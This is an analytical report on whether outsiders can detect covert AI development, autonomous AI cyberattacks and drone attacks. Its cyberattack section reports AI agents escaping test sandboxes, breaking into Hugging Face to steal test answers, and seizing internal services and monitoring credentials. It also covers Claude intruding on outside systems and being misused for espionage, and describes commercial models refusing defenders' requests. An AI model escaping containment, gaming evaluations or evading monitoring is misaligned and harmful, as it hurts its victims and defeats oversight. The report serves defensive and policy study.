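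Once a seabed data centre was running, satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. Microphones might do slightly better, but it would be hard to tell from the recordings whose site it was. The best chance of detecting the site is earlier, while the owner is building it. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site needs, and commercial ships carry transponders that report their position. Teague and colleagues think that a state trying to hide a data centre would more probably build it underground or disguise it as a factory. Diggers and lorries would still be visible during construction, but Scher and Thiergart observe that an underground data centre being built may look like any other tunnelling project.

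### The same building for shoppers and soldiers

Even when a data centre is in plain view, outsiders can learn little about its use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's data centre in Nebraska holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and runs on 237 MW. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative", even though the site belongs to an American company in an open society. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that, according to Epoch AI, even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it.

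Political scientists call the underlying problem distinguishability, which here means how well an outside observer can tell military from civilian use of the same technology. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper written at OpenAI, applies the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. States want these models throughout their economies because they raise productivity, but they also strengthen armed forces. A rival therefore has to work out whether each use is military or civilian.

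Hickey finds the problem at every stage of development. Data and algorithms are almost useless as signs of military intent. Computing power is a little better because it is physical, though a machine that models the climate can also simulate a war. Developers can adapt a trained model to a new task with a fairly small amount of specialised data, a step known as fine-tuning, so a model that answers customers' questions can become one that analyses intelligence reports. A data centre that runs shopping recommendations could be helping a cyber command later the same day without looking any different from the outside.

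Weapons hardware is much easier to interpret. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but does poorly against longer-range ones. By Hickey's account, in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea because it would have been little use against Russia's missiles. Outsiders could tell from the system's limits what it was for. A general-purpose model has no such limits that they could point to.

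Hickey also gives a reason to doubt that the biggest data centres are the right place to look for military AI. Durability and reliability matter more than speed in field equipment, so armed forces tend to use older chips and smaller models. Military research and surveillance data processing are closer to civilian work and could use ordinary chips. A satellite survey of large sites might therefore miss a drone program completely, and it might cover the computers running an autonomous cyber campaign without revealing the campaign.

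Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more than satellite images show, but Hickey, drawing on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains that states would resist because of what inspections would reveal about their military systems. The more thoroughly a technology is integrated into those systems, the more an inspection reveals about their weaknesses.

Governments may act against a data centre without being certain how it is used. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iran's state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Whether or not this was true, Amazon could not have disproved it by pointing to anything visible from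 outside the building.

### Suppliers and staff

A data centre needs generators, transformers, switches and chillers as well as chips. Baker and colleagues suggest collecting suppliers' public statements and private paperwork to find undeclared sites. These records help to show that a building is a data centre and roughly how large it will be, but the supplier may know nothing about the work done there.

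Delays in equipment deliveries can also be informative. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report on American data centres which predicts that waiting times for Chinese-made generators and transformers will "lengthen mysteriously", and which would treat this as a sign that China was diverting the equipment to its own sites. This is a weak indicator on its own, because waiting times also grow when the whole world is building data centres, and a state might hold back parts simply to hurt a competitor.

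People are the source most likely to reveal a project's purpose, because some of them know it. Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, and judge that states could use these methods within a year. Staff moves are a less direct sign. If several specialists in finding software flaws left universities for a military institute, the institute would probably be working on cyber operations, but the moves would not show whether the work was succeeding, or whether it was for attack or defence. Only two of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where researchers work. Small projects are again the hardest to detect, because they have fewer employees who might talk.

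### When a field goes quiet

The best-known case of inferring a secret weapons program from a lack of publications comes from the Second World War. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist then serving in the air force, looked in foreign journals for reactions to a discovery about uranium that he and Konstantin Petrzhak had published in 1940, and found none. He also noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

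Flyorov reached the right conclusion more than three years before the first bomb exploded. His method cost nothing and needed no access to anyone's laboratory, but it could not show how far the Americans had got or what design they had chosen. Soviet agents in Britain had already reported on bomb research the previous autumn, so the method was useful as a second, independent sign, much as radar confirms what a satellite has detected.

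The inference worked because physicists had published freely on fission until shortly before, and because a weapon was the obvious reason for them to stop. Neither condition holds for AI as a whole. Hickey notes that developers share the broad principles of their models but guard the details, and they have commercial reasons to do so. Silence from an AI company is therefore normal. It would be stronger evidence if a company kept publishing on mathematics but suddenly published nothing on one militarily useful branch of it. An analyst would still have to know that the company had been working on that branch.

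### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

One much-discussed proposal for keeping the peace requires rivals to see each other's progress in AI. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of it, and that any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" would meet with "preventive sabotage". They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

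Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. The paper recommends that states agree on an escalation ladder, so that each step is a recognisable warning, and develop ways to verify each other's activities. It also recommends deterring "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next.

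Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, and the attack is hard to overlook. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists this clear red line among the reasons nuclear deterrence succeeds. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state must recognise a dangerous project and act before its rival finishes it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that an older proposal to enforce a ban on advanced AI with airstrikes rests on the same premise, that there is some level of progress outsiders can monitor and stop in time.

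Jason Ross Arnold doubts that there is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) sets out Arnold's four objections.

The first is that chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm or a more efficient use of data can matter as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their leading models, and said better algorithms were one reason. Senator Mark Warner said that American intelligence agencies were "caught off guard", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*.

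However, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Congress that "DeepSeek did not come out of nowhere". His CSIS paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces the company to High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading firm that ranked as China's top hedge fund in 2019. Such firms often run their own data centres. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* explains that most of the chips behind R1 were Nvidia models that American rules had allowed Chinese firms to buy. An analyst could have known that a rich company with able programmers and suitable chips was working on AI, though purchase records could not have shown how good the model would be. The case supports Arnold on measuring progress, but it also suggests that agencies missed signs they could have read.

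Arnold's second objection is that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before anyone outside clearly understood what was happening. The third is that the work is spread over many companies and sites. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, and Chinese firms are harder to infiltrate, though they release many models openly. The fourth is that spying on a rival can create new problems. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the results too, and the rival may respond with secrecy or with false information that understates its progress.

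These problems can lead to opposite errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it, or it might overlook a new model design and do nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied a month later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to interfere. They also argue that today's data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and that deterrence can work without exact red lines. Verification methods such as checking the location of chips, they add, could improve visibility later.

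The reply is convincing about where the danger comes from, since governments would fear each other's projects and lack clear information about them even without MAIM. It is less convincing about whether the scheme would work. A company could start a recursion without a new building, in a data centre that had been serving customers the day before. Satellites would show that the site existed and was busy, but rivals would already know that. Until inspectors or chip-based checks can show what a site is running, a state that wanted to time its sabotage would depend on spies, and Arnold's fourth objection applies fully to them.

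### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

A recent case shows that a capability can appear without any of the physical signs. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government, but they did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates, saying only that the discoveries came "in recent months". They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

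Cryptography protects military communications, so a state that could break it easily might read or forge an enemy's orders. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone can do this yet. But a foreign government would have wanted to know about the discovery as soon as possible, and satellites could not have helped, because the models ran in data centres that would have been running anyway.

Outsiders could observe a series of defensive moves. The US government was already replacing older cryptographic methods with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers as well as conventional ones.

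| 2026 | Visible event | Natural reading at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the year | An executive order brings the federal deadline for the switch forward from 2035 to 2030 | Worry about quantum computers |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes AI-generated research on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards | AI has become good at cryptographic mathematics |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) tells operators of sensitive systems to speed up the switch immediately | Disputed |
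| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic announce their findings | AI has found weaknesses in cryptography now in use |

Before 2 December, an analyst relying on public information had little evidence to work with. Quantum computing was an ordinary explanation for both the new deadline and the military's own timetable. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* describes a June strategy under which the War Department would protect its most important systems by 2030 and the rest of the force by 2031. Anthropic's paper on lattices showed what its models could do, but it concerned the new standards, while the secret discovery concerned older methods. An analyst looking for a gap in publications like the one Flyorov noticed would instead have found this paper on a related subject.

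The NSA's call on 2 December was more revealing, although commentators disagreed about what it meant. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency firms, proposed two explanations that day: either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind current cryptography, or the NSA was worried about Anthropic's lattice result.

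The advisory gave reason to prefer Carter's first explanation. As Carter pointed out, the NSA was still recommending a set of algorithms that included lattice-based ones. It would probably not have urged faster adoption if it had lost confidence in lattices. Progress in quantum computing could also have prompted the advisory, as could a rule, due to take effect 30 days later, requiring quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases for national security systems. But the NSA also referred to recent discoveries by AI companies that affected encryption already in use, and said that several companies had disclosed the details to the government, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. A careful reader could therefore have reached roughly the right conclusion on 2 December, three days before the companies confirmed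 it and perhaps months after the discovery.

A careless reader could have misjudged the NSA advisory in either direction. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* presented it as following Anthropic's lattice paper, which turned out to be unrelated to the secret findings. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* thought it was prompted by a rumour that AI had cracked RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Officials had not said that anyone had broken current encryption, and the companies later named no algorithms, so an analyst who took the rumour as fact might have overestimated the American capability. Official statements did not settle the matter, because the NSA wrote of a "significant threat", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts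 to prevent cryptography attacks* notes, while a joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies on the same day denied any immediate and widespread threat.

A spy might have known much earlier. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that, before the rumours began, the NSA asked both companies to confine such research to small teams working closely with the agency. That request would have been as revealing to an informant in either company as the silence in the physics journals. Recruiting an informant or hacking the companies may not have been hard. The Financial Times found that both companies' security could withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state, according to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026).

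Even the careful reader could not have told what the United States meant to do. A government might hurry to protect its own systems because it expects others to make the same discovery, or because it plans to exploit the weakness and fears that others will do the same in return. In this case the openness of the call favours the innocent explanation. A state that wanted to read its rivals' messages would not advise the whole world to stop using the vulnerable methods, because those rivals could protect themselves by following the advice.

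The NSA could hardly act on this scale without being seen. It had to reach the owners, operators and vendors of many systems, and it warned that some equipment would need new hardware because its cryptography cannot be updated. Buying that hardware leaves records. A state that wanted to keep such a discovery for an attack could instead replace the cryptography on a few command links and leave everything else exposed, and a foreign analyst would probably see nothing.

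## Signs that an autonomous cyberattack has started

An attacker can develop hacking software in a data centre that looks like any other, but has to access someone else's computers to use it. Those computers keep time-stamped logs of logins, commands and data transfers, so a cyberattack leaves evidence from its first steps. How useful that evidence is as a warning depends on who holds it and how soon they look at it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face (a platform where developers share AI models and data) have published accounts of intrusions that AI carried out mostly by itself. Readers can use these accounts to check how quickly anyone noticed.

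### Who could notice first

| Observer | What they can see | How early | Why they may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacking state's operators | Orders, goals and the AI's reports | Before the first step | The AI may exceed its orders without their knowledge |
| The company that runs the AI model | Every request to the model, and often its written reasoning | At the first step | Each request can look innocent, and the attacker may not be a customer |
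| Network carriers | Who connects to whom, when, and how much data moves | At first contact with the victim | Encryption hides the contents |
| The victim | Activity on its own machines, including contact with decoys | When the intruder tries to get in, or later | An intruder with a stolen password looks like an employee |

The victim has the most direct evidence of harm, but it is hard to find among records of ordinary work. Defenders can make intruders easier to notice by setting up decoys, which are fake accounts or servers. No employee has any reason to use a decoy, so any contact with it is suspicious. But a decoy can't detect an intruder who never touches it, and none of the discoveries described below came from one.

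Carriers did not make any of these discoveries either. In the Hugging Face case, the intruding AI relayed its instructions through ordinary, reputable public websites, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). From outside, this looked like normal web traffic, so carriers had very little evidence of an attack.

The company that runs the model is much better placed to detect an attack, as long as the attacker is one of its customers. A state can avoid detection this way by using its own model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, though it cautioned that this might not hold for the jumps in ability since February 2026. Even so, an armed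 force planning a decisive attack would have good reason to accept a slightly weaker model that no foreign company could monitor.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered from activity on its customers' accounts that hackers were using its Claude model to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

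The operators posed as security firm employees testing defences, and each task they set looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. At its peak, the group's accounts were making several requests a second, which confirmed that a machine was doing the work. Anthropic spent another ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims.

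The report gives no start date, so the time from start to discovery is unknown. The group may have had enough time to get what it wanted, because the evidence suggests that its operators had already passed some of their access to other teams for longer operations. Banning the accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

Spying on the operators might have given earlier warning, but they did little of the work themselves. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for 1 to 4 hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving it. An eavesdropper would have had to intercept that short review or the original choice of target.

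Claude's mistakes helped defenders somewhat. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work, and a victim's logs record failed logins. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company did not know which model was responsible, but the intruders turned out to be OpenAI models.

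OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and no supervision of each step. They got out of the environment, guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, but the time the intrusion ended comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction.

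| 2026 (UTC) | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in earlier training runs reach the internet | An OpenAI team sees some forbidden access at about this time |
| 27 June | Agents probe OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff investigate the failure of an internal service | They find that agents had taken control of it and rebuild it; tests resume on 7 July |
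| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | Nobody acts in time |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy Hugging Face's source code | Nobody acts in time |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access | Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Agents are active again inside OpenAI's own network | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
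| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence | Both realise that they are investigating the same incident |

Hugging Face found the intrusion with an AI system that sorts its security alerts and looks for connections between them. Several of its other defences had already produced signals, but according to noze these were given too low a priority, so nobody connected them during the attack. The breach began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

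OpenAI detected the attack later than Hugging Face, although it had better evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* reported in July that the two companies had caught the intrusion simultaneously, but according to OpenAI's later chronology, its own alert came almost six days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

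A government whose military AI system escaped in the same way could sincerely deny an attack. Schneier (2026) remarks in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Attribution took a week even between two friendly companies in peacetime.

### Attacks that nobody noticed for months

The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models got into the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three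 on 23 and 24 July. By 27 July it had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

These attacks were fairly crude and relied on weaknesses such as poor passwords. In the worst of them, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Nobody had been reading the evidence before the search began, but the search took about a day, which suggests that the evidence was not especially hard to read.

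The fastest discovery in any of these cases came in one of the three incidents. A Claude model uploaded a harmful program to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and Claude had obtained credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company.

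| Case | From start to discovery | Who discovered it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Unknown | Anthropic, from account activity |
| Hugging Face intrusion, seen by the victim | Up to 58 hours from the first disclosure of data | Hugging Face, from AI-sorted security alerts |
| The same intrusion, seen by the AI's owner | 11½ days from the agents' renewed internet access | OpenAI, from an alert about its own network |
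| Anthropic's earliest test incidents | About three to four months | Anthropic, from a review of old records |
| Harmful upload to PyPI | About an hour | PyPI, from automatic checks |

The list is short and probably makes defenders look better at detection than they are, because it can include only intrusions that someone has found. More cases have come to light since. OpenAI found three additional incidents within days of its first disclosure (The Straits Times, *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing*, 2026), and Anthropic reported a fourth in September (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

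However, the test incidents may understate how well AI companies can monitor their paying customers. Both companies ran the tests without safeguards that they apply to public products. When OpenAI later ran its normal review system on a sample of the agents' work, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

### Usable warning time in hours

The Hugging Face intrusion was not a decisive action, but its timings allow a worked example. The theft of source code can stand in for irreversible harm, since nobody can take back a stolen copy. It came 44 hours after the first disclosure of data. Hugging Face needed up to 58 hours to detect the intrusion, check it and cut off access, so its usable warning time was roughly

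44 − 58 = −14 hours.

OpenAI could have started counting when its agents reached the internet on 8 July, 121 hours before the theft. Its alert came 276 hours after that moment, which gives

121 − 276 = −155 hours,

without allowing any time to check the alert. OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors its models' written reasoning, and says that this would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. It now expects staff to pause a test if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. On those figures the warning time would have been at least

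24 + 44 − 0.5 = 67.5 hours.

The last figure is optimistic because OpenAI is judging its own system with hindsight. It should not reassure a government, because an enemy state would not share its internal alerts, and the victim of a real attack would be in Hugging Face's position.

A deliberate attack could also be faster. In Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign, Claude took 1 to 4 hours to break in and, in a separate example, 2 to 6 hours to copy a database. With human review, these two stages would take about 3 to 10½ hours in total, plus the time needed to move through the network between them. A defender who could detect, check and decide within 3 hours would therefore have had a reasonable chance of stopping such an operation before the data left.

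Three hours is more than ten times the 17 minutes that Blair's reconstruction allows for the same jobs after a missile launch. Missile warning teams can work in minutes because they know exactly what they are looking for and have rehearsed what to do. Defenders have those three hours only if the attacker has not planted its software in advance.

### How AI helps the defender

AI can help victims detect and check attacks faster. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and also used AI agents to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. It says this took hours, while such work would usually take days. The agents had to separate real damage from the intruder's decoy activity and decode disguised data. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets in them.

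The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. Finding and installing a suitable model during an attack takes up some of the time that AI is supposed to save, so Hugging Face advises others to have one ready beforehand.

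There is a good case that defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, because a defender can run its AI over every log all the time, while an attacker has to avoid a mistake at every step. But Hugging Face's experience is better evidence that AI speeds up analysis than that it speeds up detection, since its system flagged the compromise only after the agents had been inside for a day or more. The analysis was quick partly because the security team had recovered some of the intruder's own records from outside the company's network, and a state attacker might not leave such records where defenders could find them.

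Faster detection also helps little if the decision that follows is slow. OpenAI is building a way to stop its tests automatically when staff do not respond to an alert. A company loses little by halting a test because of a false alarm, but a military command that let software disconnect its radar network on suspicion could blind itself, and an enemy might set off the alarm for that purpose.

Attackers can also target the monitoring. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them to hide. Unlike a missile in flight, which cannot tamper with the satellite that monitors it, an intruder inside a network may well be able to reach the machines that keep the logs.

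### What the AI Security Institute's test measured

Researchers have measured AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks in much more detail than defenders' ability to detect them. AISI tests models by having them attack cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

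In December 2026 the institute reported a far stronger result on Zero Energy, its hardest range. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the whole network in every run they completed, without human help. The designers had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face intrusion, had never succeeded.

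The task was easier because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Switching off safeguards is reasonable in a test of what a hostile state could do, since that state would also switch them off. The absence of defenders matters more here. AISI has said of its ranges in general that they lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts, so a model can take many actions that would set off alerts without being stopped. The extra access may also have let the models skip some early steps at which a real defender could have caught them.

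The result is strong evidence that AI can attack a well-built network cheaply and without supervision, but almost no evidence about whether anyone would notice. To test detection, testers would have to run the same attack on a network with working sensors and staff, and record whether the first alert that somebody acted on came before the damage. They would also need to run the network for some weeks without an attack to measure how often the staff raised false alarms.

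### Comparison with a missile launch

A cyberattack does badly on almost every part of the five-property test except time. It has no equivalent of a missile's exhaust plume. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* observes that the intruder at Hugging Face used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy. Speed is probably the nearest thing to a signature, because no human hacker issues several commands a second for hours. But plenty of legitimate software does, and an attacker worried about being detected this way can slow down.

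It becomes clear only afterwards when an autonomous cyberattack started. OpenAI's chronology begins on 20 April, when an agent wrote a stray file, but at least four later dates are also defensible. Signs are just as hard to link to a hostile act. The staff who investigated the alert of 27 June correctly traced it to an authorised security test, so they let the test continue. The source of an attack can also be unclear. Hugging Face had the intruder's activity in its logs for a week before it learned whose it was.

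Time is the exception, because intruders have so far needed hours or days, while a missile needs half an hour. Defenders have mostly been unaware of the attack during that time, but they can change that, unlike a missile's flight time.

### The outages of November 2026

Several American computer systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) describes a worldwide failure of Microsoft's email and office services, followed on Friday by a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network that stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. It was the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had problems on Monday, as did Apple, Marriott and a classified National Security Agency network on Tuesday.

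The failures hit transport, banking, communications and intelligence within a week, which would have alarmed anyone watching for a cyberattack on the United States. The researcher Rohit Krishnan calculated that this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley told reporters that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in the history of the world, and some Americans began to stockpile food, water and batteries, according to The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*

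The government said that it had "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them. The explanations were ordinary and mostly different. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, Apple blamed an internal update, and the aviation agency's old equipment was overloaded. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, also pointed to ageing systems, according to Global Times' *US tech outages*.

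The outages were partly connected, however. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to install patches. HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up properly after patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. Outages can therefore cluster because many organisations are reacting to the same news, so showing that the cluster was too large to be chance would not have been enough to show an attack.

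Better evidence would have come from inside the affected organisations. If a system fails minutes after its own engineers change something, and recovers when they undo the change, the cause is probably a fault. An attack should leave some activity that no employee can account for. If investigators found the same unexplained account or program at an airline, a bank and an intelligence agency, that would be strong evidence of a single attacker. But each organisation holds only its own logs, so the organisations would have to compare logs quickly. Hugging Face and OpenAI did this by accident, and it took them a week.

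The choice of targets and the timing are also some evidence against an attack. An attacker trying to disable a country's defences would want the important systems to fail together and stay down. These failures were spread over several days, affected a music service and a hotel website, and mostly ended within hours. Unusual movements by a foreign navy or air force would have suggested an attack, and a different kind of sensor would have detected them, just as radar provides a separate check on a satellite's warning of a missile launch.

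None of these checks is conclusive in the first hour. An attacker could tamper with an update before the victim installs it, and the victim's engineers would at first see exactly what Apple's engineers saw. Microsoft traced its fault to work that had begun months earlier, and some of the other organisations had not named a cause by the end of the week. That week, officials could truthfully say that they had no evidence of an attack, but they could have said the same early in a real attack.

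Weeks like this may become more common. As AI finds more flaws, organisations have to install more patches in a hurry, and some of those patches will cause outages. Defenders then have more accidental failures to investigate, and can more easily mistake the first effects of an attack for another bad update.

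## Signs that an attack by drones or other autonomous weapons has started

A hundred armed drones over an air base are clearly not a technical fault, whereas engineers can mistake a faulty update for a cyberattack. Building, moving and launching physical weapons all leave traces. Whether these traces give useful warning depends on how far away a defender can detect them and whether they look like an attack at the time.

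### What gives a drone away

| Sign | What a defender could notice | What autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Parts crossing a border, trucks or containers near a base | Little, though the attacker needs fewer pilots |
| Launch | Drones leaving a truck, ship or field | Nothing |
| Radio link | Commands going to the drone and video coming back | Removes it |
| Radar reflection | A small, slow object close to the ground | Nothing |
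| Noise | Propellers, over a short distance | Nothing |

The radio link is the most useful of these signs to a defender, who can listen for it, trace it and jam it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that drones have a smaller electronic signature when they rely less on control signals. A fully autonomous drone does not need to transmit or receive anything.

An autonomous drone still reflects radar and makes noise, because these signs come from its body and motors, but both are weak. A small drone can fly low enough for trees and buildings to hide it, and on radar it may look like a large bird. Its propellers are loud up close, but wind or traffic drowns them out a short distance away. Autonomy therefore removes the sign that often reaches a defender first and leaves only signs with a short range.

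Seawater absorbs most radio waves, so an underwater drone that follows a submarine has to run largely on its own software. Defenders have never had much of a radio link to detect underwater, so they have had to rely on sound.

### Why a piloted and an autonomous drone look the same

The drones that Ukraine used against Russian air bases in June 2025 show how little hardware separates remotely piloted drones from autonomous ones. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes a drone with a small computer, a webcam, a mobile network modem and ArduPilot, a free autopilot program. The autopilot keeps the drone level and can fly it along a planned route, while a distant pilot steers using the camera picture. An engineer could make the same drone choose its own target by loading an image-recognition program onto the computer. The drone's shape, speed, sound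 and radar reflection would stay the same.

A modem on a drone doesn't prove that a person was flying it, since an autonomous drone can carry one that is switched off. Investigators might learn more from a captured drone if they could read its memory. Ukraine's launch trucks blew up after the drones had left, which CSIS interprets as a way to stop Russia from studying the technology.

Some analysts have looked for signs of autonomy in the way a drone flies. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* infers from pauses in one drone's footage that the drone had to hover while a slow onboard AI program finished its calculations. That is possible, but a pilot waiting for delayed video over a mobile network would hover too. An autonomous drone with faster chips would also not need to pause.

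A defender can find out whether attacking drones are autonomous by jamming their control link, because piloted drones lose their way and autonomous ones keep coming. If the drones are autonomous, the defender has then used some of the few minutes available on a countermeasure that does not work.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones launched from inside Russia. Planning had taken more than 18 months. According to CSIS, the service smuggled about 150 drones into the country and launched 117 of them at four bases. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

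The Security Service of Ukraine's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis* describes how agents set up a haulage company as cover in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, with premises near the local office of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. They bought five trucks and hired drivers, who carried ordinary cargo for a time. The drones travelled under the roofs of wooden cabins, with batteries and solar panels to keep them charged in temperatures as low as minus 40. The drivers believed they were delivering prefabricated houses.

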